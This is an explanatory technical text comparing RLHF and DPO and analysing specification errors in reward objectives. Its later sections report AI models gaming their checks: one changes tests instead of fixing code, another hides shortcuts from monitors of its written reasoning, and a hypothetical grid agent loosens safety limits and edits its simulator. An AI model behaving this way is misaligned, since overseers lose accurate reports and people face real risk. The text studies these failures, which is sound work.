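where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the language model's policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

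The second step is to take logarithms and rearrange, which gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward is β times the log-probability ratio between the trained model and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Conversely, any policy π that can produce the same answers as the reference model is the best policy for the reward β log(π/π_ref). This is true even of a model that produces gibberish, so, as with the loose wire, the existence of such a reward doesn't show that a trained network pursues it.

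In the third step, the engineer puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, so the term that depends only on the prompt cancels. If y_w is the answer a person chose and y_l is the one they rejected, the probability of that choice is

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

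The last step is to choose the language model π that makes the recorded choices most probable under this formula. DPO thus keeps the observation model and the penalty from RLHF but drops the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as implicit in the formula's use of the reference model.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose the prompt is "What should Rosa drink on a cold evening?" and the only possible answers are "herbal tea" and "coffee". The reference model gives tea a probability of 0.2 and coffee a probability of 0.8. People who compare the two answers choose tea 75% of the time. Let β be 1.

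With RLHF, the engineer first fits the rewards. A 75% preference for tea requires a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.10, so the reward can be 1.10 for tea and 0 for coffee. The best policy multiplies tea's reference probability by 3 and coffee's by 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing 0.6 by their sum, 1.4, gives a probability of about 0.43 for tea.

With DPO, the engineer looks for a policy under which the formula gives 0.75. This happens when the odds of tea against coffee are three times those in the reference model. The reference odds were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the new odds must be 0.75, which again makes the probability of tea 0.43.

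The engineer can also recover the reward from the finished policy. The log-probability ratio is log(0.43/0.2) = 0.76 for tea and log(0.57/0.8) = −0.34 for coffee. Both values are 0.34 below the rewards that RLHF used. This difference is log 1.4, the term that depends only on the prompt.

The final policy still recommends coffee more often than tea, although most people prefer tea. Always recommending tea would earn a reward of 1.10 but incur a penalty of log 5, or 1.61. If the engineer halves β, the odds of tea rise to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the model recommends tea 69% of the time.

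### When the two methods provably agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, set out precise conditions under which the two methods give the same policy. Their Theorem 2.2 makes three assumptions:

- Both methods optimise exactly.
- There is no reference model. A bonus for randomness, called *entropy*, takes the place of the penalty.
- The reward models that RLHF can choose from match the policies that DPO can choose from. Every available reward function is the log-probability that some available policy gives to each answer, and every available policy supplies one.

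Under these assumptions the two methods return the same policy from the same comparisons, however few there are. Suppose π̂ is the policy that fits the comparisons best. Because the classes match, the best-fitting reward is log π̂(y | x). The second stage of RLHF maximises the average of this reward plus the entropy. That sum equals −KL(π‖π̂), which is highest when π is π̂, so RLHF returns the policy that DPO finds directly.

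A second theorem reintroduces the reference model. It also assumes that the language model can represent the policies that would be best if it could represent any policy.

Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source evidence that training on newly sampled answers consistently beats using only the recorded pairs. This is surprising because the results above make the second stage of RLHF look pointless. The reward model learns about people only from the human comparisons, so it can't contain more information about them than the comparisons do. Sampling new answers and scoring them with the reward model doesn't add any human judgements either.

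### Why RLHF often does better in practice

Swamy and colleagues trained language models from the Pythia series to write summaries, meeting the theorem's conditions as closely as they could. The reward model was the same network as the language model, plus one extra layer. It started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons.

Both methods used DPO as the optimiser. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. All other settings were the same, including the number of training steps.

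The online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. A model already trained with offline DPO also improved after a round of online training that used no new human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues argue that several other explanations can't fully account for the gap, though they allow that these factors may contribute. Nearly tripling the online training set with additional prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Both versions used the same penalty, so it seems unlikely that online training does better by keeping the model closer to the reference. Online training also improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, which suggests that the gap isn't explained by reward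 models being better at learning from varied data.

Their own explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than choosing the right turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple check from limited data, and reinforcement learning can then be used to find the turns. DPO has to learn the turns directly from the comparisons, so its search includes many policies that are not optimal for any simple reward.

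This difficulty remains even though an identity joins the two methods. An engineer can turn a policy into its reward by taking a logarithm, but turning a reward into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The probability that a policy assigns to the first word of a summary has to reflect how good all the possible continuations are, whereas the reward model only has to score the finished summary.

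Some evidence supports this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one as large as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. If the explanation is right, the online version should also lose its lead on tasks where checking an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. When the summaries were only two words long, the lead fell to about one percentage point. The other task used ROUGE-L as its score, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. To predict this score, a reward model would have to memorise the human summaries, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. On this task, online training gave no improvement over offline DPO.

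The two-word result is weaker because such short summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. This objection applies less to the ROUGE-L result, since a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Because of the identity, a model trained with DPO contains a reward function, which an engineer can compute as β log(π/π_ref). Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an *implicit* reward model. An *explicit* one adds an output layer that turns the language model's internal summary of the whole answer into a number. Both can start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss function. Earlier studies, including work by Swamy and colleagues, had found that implicit reward models were usually worse than explicit ones at predicting which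 of two new answers people would prefer.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them, so the reason suggested by the maze argument, that it has to learn both, is wrong. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while its probability of producing a correct answer hardly changes. If it separates them by a margin of β, the probability of a correct answer need only rise by a factor of about 2.7. A model that originally found a correct answer once in a billion attempts could still find one less than three times in a billion.

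They tested this on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The task was to recognise a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. The implicit reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, and the explicit one in 98.0%. The language model behind the implicit reward model produced no correct routes.

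Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how each model handles wording. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing. An implicit one bases its score on the probabilities of the answer's specific tokens. If training makes "yes" a more likely reply, "sure" may become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible first words must add up to 1. The implicit reward for "sure" then falls, even though it means the same thing as "yes".

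In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these replies perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so training had taught the implicit models to rank the reworded replies backwards.

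The effect was smaller with more realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows how often, on average, the reward models picked the preferred answer.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
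| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Similar problems with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row shows the opposite result, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why. An engineer therefore can't assume that the explicit model will always be more accurate.

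These results don't refute Swamy and colleagues' explanation, because Razin and colleagues measure how accurately a reward model ranks answers, while Swamy and colleagues mainly compare the answers the finished language models write. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of producing answers may explain why DPO yields weaker language models, even if it doesn't explain why implicit reward models rank less accurately. They suggest that reliance on particular wording could be another reason for DPO's weaker results.

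### A policy too limited to express the reward

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that such differences can remain even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The original derivation lets the policy assign any probability to any answer. But a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so some reward functions don't correspond to any policy that it can represent.

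In a kitchen version of their example, a model can recommend tea, cocoa or coffee, and the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1$$

for tea, cocoa and coffee. The reference model has θ = 0, so it recommends each drink a third of the time and earns an average reward of 2. Cocoa is the best drink, but this model can't make tea more likely without making cocoa less likely.

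Now suppose that almost all the recorded comparisons are between tea and coffee, and let β be 1. Tea's reward is higher by 1, so people choose it over coffee 73% of the time. DPO can match this figure only by setting θ to 1. The model then recommends tea 67% of the time, coffee 24% and cocoa 9%. Although the data are accurate, training has lowered the model's average reward to 1.85.

RLHF with the correct reward function would set θ to about −1, and the model would then recommend cocoa about 67% of the time, for an average reward of 2.42. If most of the comparisons had been between tea and cocoa, DPO would have set θ to −0.5 and raised the average to 2.20. The result of DPO therefore depends on which pairs people compared. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards that the policy can express, with each pair of answers weighted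 by how often it appears in the data.

A language model is much more flexible than a policy with one adjustable number, so the example shows only that the failure is possible. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, *AuxDPO*, which adds an adjustable number for each answer in the training data to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The improvement from AuxDPO is large, but it is indirect evidence for the theory, since the extra numbers might help for other reasons.

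### When the reward model is the weaker one

The three-drinks example favours RLHF because its reward model is correct. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, consider what happens when the reward model, the language model or both are too limited. They again assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score each final policy by its true reward minus the usual penalty.

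| | The reward model can express the true reward | The reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The language model can express the best policy** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **The language model cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either may do better, but they are equal if the two classes match |

The top-right case favours DPO because RLHF maximises a faulty reward, while DPO does not use a reward model. In the bottom-right case, both models are inadequate, but the methods still agree as long as the models have the same limitations. Even then, DPO can do better than either standard method if people compare newly sampled answers during training. When only the language model is too limited, new comparisons do not always let DPO catch up with RLHF.

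Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, an older and fairly small language model, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. When they limited the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF with the true reward did better than a version of DPO that used newly sampled answers. When they instead limited the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer, DPO did better. DPO also did better when they limited both models, and they attribute this to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

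They also studied what happens when both models are adequate but data is scarce. Suppose an answer has d measurable features and people care about only k of them. A reward model can exploit this by looking for a few features that matter. In the policy, however, the probability of each token also depends on what may follow it, so many features can matter even when the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which the error after n comparisons is roughly proportional to

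$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model,}\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO.}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69 and d is 1,000. If the constants are similar, DPO would need about fourteen times as many comparisons to be equally accurate.

That advantage depends on how engineers fit the reward model. The first formula applies to a method that strictly limits the number of features used, which can be very slow to compute. For a faster method, the proven error bound is the square root of that amount, which is larger because the amount is below one. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only with on the order of d² comparisons, which is a million here. With that many comparisons, the faster method's bound is about 0.008, while DPO's lower limit is 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the faster method beats DPO in this range, although it may do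 so in practice. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit ones when data was scarce.

### A reference model that disagrees with people

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also depends on the reference model. From the formula for the best policy, they obtain

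$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

They claim that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if this sum is positive for every pair in the data, so that the best policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the tea and coffee example with β = 1, the sum is −1.39 + 1.10 = −0.29, so the condition fails.

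Yet RLHF and DPO both gave tea a probability of 0.43 in that example. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra holds whatever the sign. They argue that the two objectives diverge because DPO's loss keeps falling as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. This didn't happen in the example because a quarter of the choices went to coffee, so past a certain point, making tea more likely relative to coffee would have raised the loss. If the data contains only one choice for each pair, nothing in that pair's data sets such a limit.

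RLHF would stop at the right point if it had the true reward. In practice it has to estimate the reward from the same choices, and a flexible enough reward model would also keep widening the gap between the two answers. The divergence that Yang and colleagues describe is therefore between a policy fitted to limited data and one that is best for the true reward, and it can occur in RLHF too.

They also warn that DPO training may stall before the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more than the reference model did, even if the rejected answer is still more likely. As that improvement over the reference model grows, each further training step has a weaker effect.

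In measurements on Llama 3 8B Instruct with β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. This figure probably overstates how often the reference model had worse judgement than people. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the term for the reference model had a standard deviation of about 47. An answer's probability falls with each token, so two equally good answers of different lengths can easily differ by this much.

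In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by training it to imitate the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then used the rest of the data for preference training, comparing DPO with their own method, *constrained preference optimisation*, which requires a larger margin in favour of the preferred answer. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rates, corrected for answer length, were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for the new method. With an ordinary reference model and a different judge, the results were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for the new method.

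This is good evidence that DPO performs worse when it starts from a poor reference model. It doesn't test whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent, because the researchers left two-stage RLHF out of the comparison. Their method also changes the objective. With a large enough margin, it would make the model in the drinks example recommend tea more often than coffee, whereas the original objective with β = 1 favours coffee.

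### Choosing between the methods

A developer might choose DPO because it is simpler than RLHF and, in theory, has the same best policy. But one method may still give better results than the other with the developer's own data and models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, which method does better depends on how much the models can express, how much data is available and which modelling assumptions are wrong.

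Developers can check some of this before a full training run. They can train a small and a large reward model on the same comparisons. If the small one is nearly as accurate, judging answers is probably simple, and a separate reward model is more likely to be worthwhile. They can also count how often each kind of answer appears in the comparisons. If the best answers rarely appear, like cocoa in the three-drinks example, developers should collect more comparisons that include them before relying on DPO.

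After DPO training, an engineer can calculate the implicit reward of any answer from the log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to it. The engineer should test this reward on comparisons the model has not seen, then test it again with the answers reworded but their meaning unchanged. If the rewording changes the ranking, the model has probably learned the wording of the preferred answers rather than what people liked about them.

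Developers can also combine the two methods. They start with DPO, train an explicit reward model on the same comparisons, then use it to rank new answers for another round of training. This improved the model in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment without any further human judgements, but it made little or no difference in their two-word and ROUGE-L tests, so developers should try it on a small scale first.

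## Errors that appear when the objective is written out

RLHF and DPO both train a model towards some objective, whether or not anyone writes that objective down. Writing it down is an easy way to find mistakes. The engineer lists everything that raises or lowers the score, then asks which histories score highest. If a history that nobody wants scores near the top, the design contains a *specification error*, a difference between the objective it gives the agent and what its designers wanted.

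### Candidates on different scales

The mixture utility W adds scores from different candidates, which makes sense only if the candidates share a scale. Suppose one engineer wrote the tea candidate with scores out of 1, and a colleague wrote the coffee candidate with scores out of 10. Every coffee score is then ten times larger than it would be on the tea candidate's scale, while the robot's starting probabilities are still 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee.

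| Actions | Answer heard | W with a shared scale | W with coffee out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | none | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Serve coffee | none | 0.4 | 4 |
| Ask, serve tea | "tea" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ask, serve coffee | "tea" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask, serve tea | "coffee" | −0.1 | −1 |
| Ask, serve coffee | "coffee" | 0.9 | 9 |

The last column shows the mistake, where serving Rosa coffee she never asked for scores more than four times as much as serving her the tea she asked for.

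The mistake is harder to see in the robot's behaviour. If Rosa is out and can't answer, the robot makes coffee, because coffee has an expected score of 4 and tea 0.6, although it still thinks she probably wants tea. If she is at home, asking and obeying is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.14, so the robot correctly asks and obeys. An engineer who tested it only while Rosa was at home would therefore miss the mistake. The robot would serve coffee without asking her only if the coffee scores were more than 13.5 times too large.

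More data about Rosa's choices won't determine the scale of her utility function. If she wants coffee, she makes the same choices whether her utility function is out of 1 or out of 10, even when she is choosing between gambles. Her mistakes don't reveal the scale either, although people probably make fewer when they care more. In the Boltzmann model, a choice depends only on β times the value of each option, so a β of 2 with scores out of 1 predicts exactly the same behaviour as a β of 0.2 with scores out of 10. An engineer can set the scale by assuming the same β for every candidate utility function, but that means assuming that someone who makes more mistakes cares less.

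Adding a constant to one candidate is usually harmless. If the engineer adds 7 to every coffee score, W rises by 7 times the probability of coffee after each history. For a robot that updates by Bayes's rule, that probability averages 0.4 whatever the robot does, so every policy gains 2.8 and the ranking stays the same. But a robot that believes whatever Rosa says could gain by getting her to say "coffee".

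Philosophers meet the same problem under *moral uncertainty*, when someone assigns probabilities to several moral theories and has to compare the stakes under each. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large under every theory. In the kitchen example, this removes the factor of ten and the robot serves tea again. But it also removes real differences in stakes. Suppose Rosa would slightly prefer tea if the tea candidate is correct, but tea would make her ill if the coffee candidate is correct. Lockhart's rule treats these stakes as equal, so the robot serves tea.

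The rule also makes the choice depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose the robot could also serve salted tea, which scores −9 under the tea candidate and 0 under the coffee candidate. The tea candidate's scores for tea, coffee and salted tea are 1, 0 and −9, which the rule rescales to 1, 0.9 and 0. Coffee is now worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 against 0.6 for tea, so the robot switches to coffee. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended equalising the variance of the scores instead of the range. The robot still switches in this example if every drink counts equally in the variance.

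Nick Bostrom suggested avoiding a common scale by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. An engineer would then have to specify the bargaining rules and what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

The engineer can sometimes fix the scale by using an outcome that should matter equally under every candidate. Rosa's candidates originally both subtracted 0.1 for a question. If the engineer believes that interruptions bother Rosa equally whichever drink she wants, a coffee candidate that subtracts 1 must be ten times too large.

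### What RLHF maximises when people disagree

RLHF fits one reward function to everybody's choices, as if a single person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out what this method maximises when people have different utility functions. In their model, each person's utility for an answer is between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person chooses one answer over another, based on the difference in utility multiplied by β. The value of β is the same for everyone, and a higher β means more consistent choices.

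With enough data, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their *Borda scores*. An answer's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$B(y)=\sum_z \mu(z)\,P(y\text{ beats }z),$$

where μ(z) is how often answer z comes up in the comparisons. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, RLHF gives the answer with the highest Borda score every time. DPO gives the same result in this model.

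Suppose an office robot has to serve everyone the same drink. One person in five values coffee at 1 and tea at 0. The rest value tea at 0.1 and coffee at 0. Coffee has the higher average utility, 0.2 against 0.08. If β is 10, the coffee drinkers choose coffee almost every time, and the others choose tea 73% of the time. Coffee therefore wins only about 42% of comparisons, and RLHF trains the robot to serve tea.

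The coffee drinkers care ten times as much, but each of them can add at most one win per comparison, and the tea drinkers, whose preference is mild, already choose tea most of the time. As β rises, people with mild preferences choose almost as consistently as people with strong ones, so the data contain less information about how much anyone cares.

Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. The office example alone gives a ratio of 0.2/0.08 = 2.5. Their bounds use the quantity

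$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 5 when β is 10.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on leaving the reference model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

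The result in the first row holds even with unlimited data, because populations with different best answers can produce identical comparisons. A method that linked several choices by the same person might do better.

The exponential growth in the last row comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can give. Suppose nearly everyone values coffee at 1, tea at 0.1 and barley water at 0, while two people in 10,000 value barley water at 1 and the other drinks at 0. With β at 10, barley water beats coffee in about 2.5 comparisons out of 10,000, and tea beats coffee in about 2.2. If nearly all the comparisons involve coffee, barley water gets a higher reward than tea.

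This does no harm as long as the model can recommend coffee. But suppose the reference model almost never mentions coffee, and the limit keeps the trained model close to it. Training can then only shift recommendations between tea and barley water, and it favours barley water. The average utility is 0.0002, whereas tea would have given 0.1. If developers also choose the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion can exceed any bound that depends on β alone. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model itself.

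Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the limit. In the barley-water example, tea beats barley water directly, so this method would choose tea. The method has no reward function, and how well an answer does depends on which answers it is compared with, so an engineer can't check the method by listing the highest-scoring answers.

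These are worst cases, and a real population may lose much less. The comparison with average utility also raises the problem of scale again, because averaging over people makes sense only if one person's 0.1 means the same as another's. The model ensures this by giving everyone the same β.

### Means scored as ends

A reward function can assign reward to steps towards a goal as well as to the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them.

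Their model has three states. In a kitchen version, a robot bakes bread for Rosa. An hour of waiting is worth 0, an hour of kneading −1 because of the noise, and an hour with a fresh loaf 20. After a loaf, the robot goes back to waiting, with a 1% chance each hour of getting the ingredients to start again. While kneading, it can either bake the loaf or keep kneading. If it always bakes, it waits about 100 hours for every hour of kneading and every loaf, so it averages (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 an hour.

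Suppose an engineer gives kneading a score of 1, because kneading leads to bread. Under this score, always baking gives an average of (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21 an hour, and kneading for ever gives an average of 1. A robot that maximises the score therefore kneads for ever, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible.

A much smaller error has the same effect. The *value* of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on, relative to its long-run average. If waiting has a value of 0, kneading has a value of 18.6 and a loaf 19.8, because kneading is only one step from a loaf. Under a score of 93% true reward and 7% value, kneading earns about 0.37 an hour and always baking averages 0.20, so the robot kneads for ever. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any share of value, however small, if the goal is worth enough and the wait to return to it is long enough.

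Learning the reward from people's choices can make the share much larger. People who compare two short clips of behaviour consider what each clip will lead to, but the usual algorithm treats their choice as a judgement of only what the clip shows. If each clip shows a single step and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

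The error is so damaging in the kitchen because the robot can't return to the loaf often and can stay in a state that has high value but low reward. The same combination occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but the learned reward scored the top rung highly, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing. Its learned score rewards getting a patient to hold off washing for a minute, and a cured patient stops coming, so the therapist never moves on to longer periods.

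An engineer can check for this error by calculating what the agent would score for staying in each state forever or repeating each short loop. Andrew Ng and colleagues published a remedy in 1999, which is to reward changes in value instead of value itself. The robot then gets a bonus when it starts kneading, gets nothing more for continuing, and loses the bonus when it returns to waiting. This requires knowing which part of the score is value, and a reward learned from choices doesn't separate that part from the rest.

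The theorem about small shares covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues add that their definition, an exact weighted average of reward and value, is probably too strict to hold in real settings.

### Proxies under strong optimisation

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later argued, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), that fixing such errors one at a time will not be enough for very capable agents. They consider an agent that maximises a fixed score over outcomes, regardless of how it brings them about. They call the score a *proxy* because it only approximates what people want.

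Their example is a program that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score falls with each outage and rises when the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The program loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The score is now excellent, but the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less capable program could not have made either change.

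The general argument rests on a comparison of two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second understands the world but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange everything to suit that goal. The paper assumes that the second agent does much worse on average, and calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two agents' average results.

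How much must the designers tell a capable agent to stay above the threshold? Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe. The outcomes fall into 1,000 large groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designers don't know which. Whichever group it is, the agent will pick the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. If the threshold is a 50% chance of safety, the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of about half the groups. This takes at least

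$$1{,}000\times\left(0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\right)\approx 2{,}300\text{ bits}$$

of information about what people want. The paper's main theorem has the same form. In place of the 1,000, it has one divided by the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

The theorem requires only enough information to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far less than a full description of one. Marklund and colleagues think the amount required in practice is prohibitive, because describing one complete future of a company's software might take terabytes and the designers might need to cover millions or billions of futures. But with one safe outcome in 100 and a billion groups, the requirement is about 290 megabytes, which a developer could supply. Their argument works only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily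 rare as well as hard to predict.

It also depends on how far the agent can generalise. The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes, but the paper argues that this barely helps if all the outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable. In a kitchen, they are not equally attainable. No robot can bring about one exact history of Rosa's morning, but it can nearly always bring about some history in which she gets tea.

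The theorems also assume that what the agent can bring about is independent of what people want. This is false for Rosa's original robot. The engineer wrote W without knowing which drink she wanted, so W contains no information about her actual preference, yet the robot averages 0.9. It gets the information from her answer, and which answer it can hear depends on what she wants. Marklund and colleagues suggest that learning preferences during operation might reduce the risk. W is a fixed objective that already includes such learning, so an agent with a fixed objective can still use new information about people.

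Another precaution is to limit how hard the agent optimises. The paper proves that even a proxy with very little information can improve on having no information if the agent must stay close enough to a harmless starting policy. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the agent in this way. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists for some proxy, but it does not show how to find the limit for a proxy that a developer already has.

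### Training pressure on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google published figures on how a model's shortcuts changed during a training run that put direct pressure on its written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by changing a test instead of fixing the code.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

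If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while those the model discussed fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring only the vocabulary would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

We can sometimes predict the direction of such a change by listing the scored quantities. Suppose the pressure is a penalty, so that a solution earns 1 if it passes the tests and loses 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Suppose also that honest work passes 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes.

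| What the model does | Average reward from the tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the penalty, honest work scores higher than an openly discussed shortcut, but a shortcut that goes unmentioned scores higher than both. A model can learn to take the unmentioned shortcut without planning to hide anything, as with the models that learned to please simulated users.

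Google attributes the change to pressure on the reasoning because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

The list helps only if the engineer makes it by recording what text the scoring program actually receives in the running system. A penalty can apply to text that its designers never meant it to cover, and a list based on the intended design would leave that text out.

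In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes a similar calculation for agents that earn a reward for finishing a task and lose part of it if an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. With the figures above, if a monitor inspects the solution instead of the reasoning and catches 70% of shortcuts, a shortcut earns 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is more than honest work earns. Honest work would earn more only if the monitor caught more than 80% of shortcuts. Baum argues that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive, and that further training can make an agent better at evading them.

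Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the evaluators detected cheating, because a count based on what the model wrote would also have fallen in Google's run.

### Where the scores come from

A written-out objective shows what scores highest, but not how each score arose. In the table with the coffee scores out of 10, W gives 0.6 to serving tea unasked and 4 to serving coffee. Each figure is a probability multiplied by a score, 0.6 × 1 for tea and 0.4 × 10 for coffee. Another robot could reach the same figures from 0.2 × 3 for tea and 0.8 × 5 for coffee.

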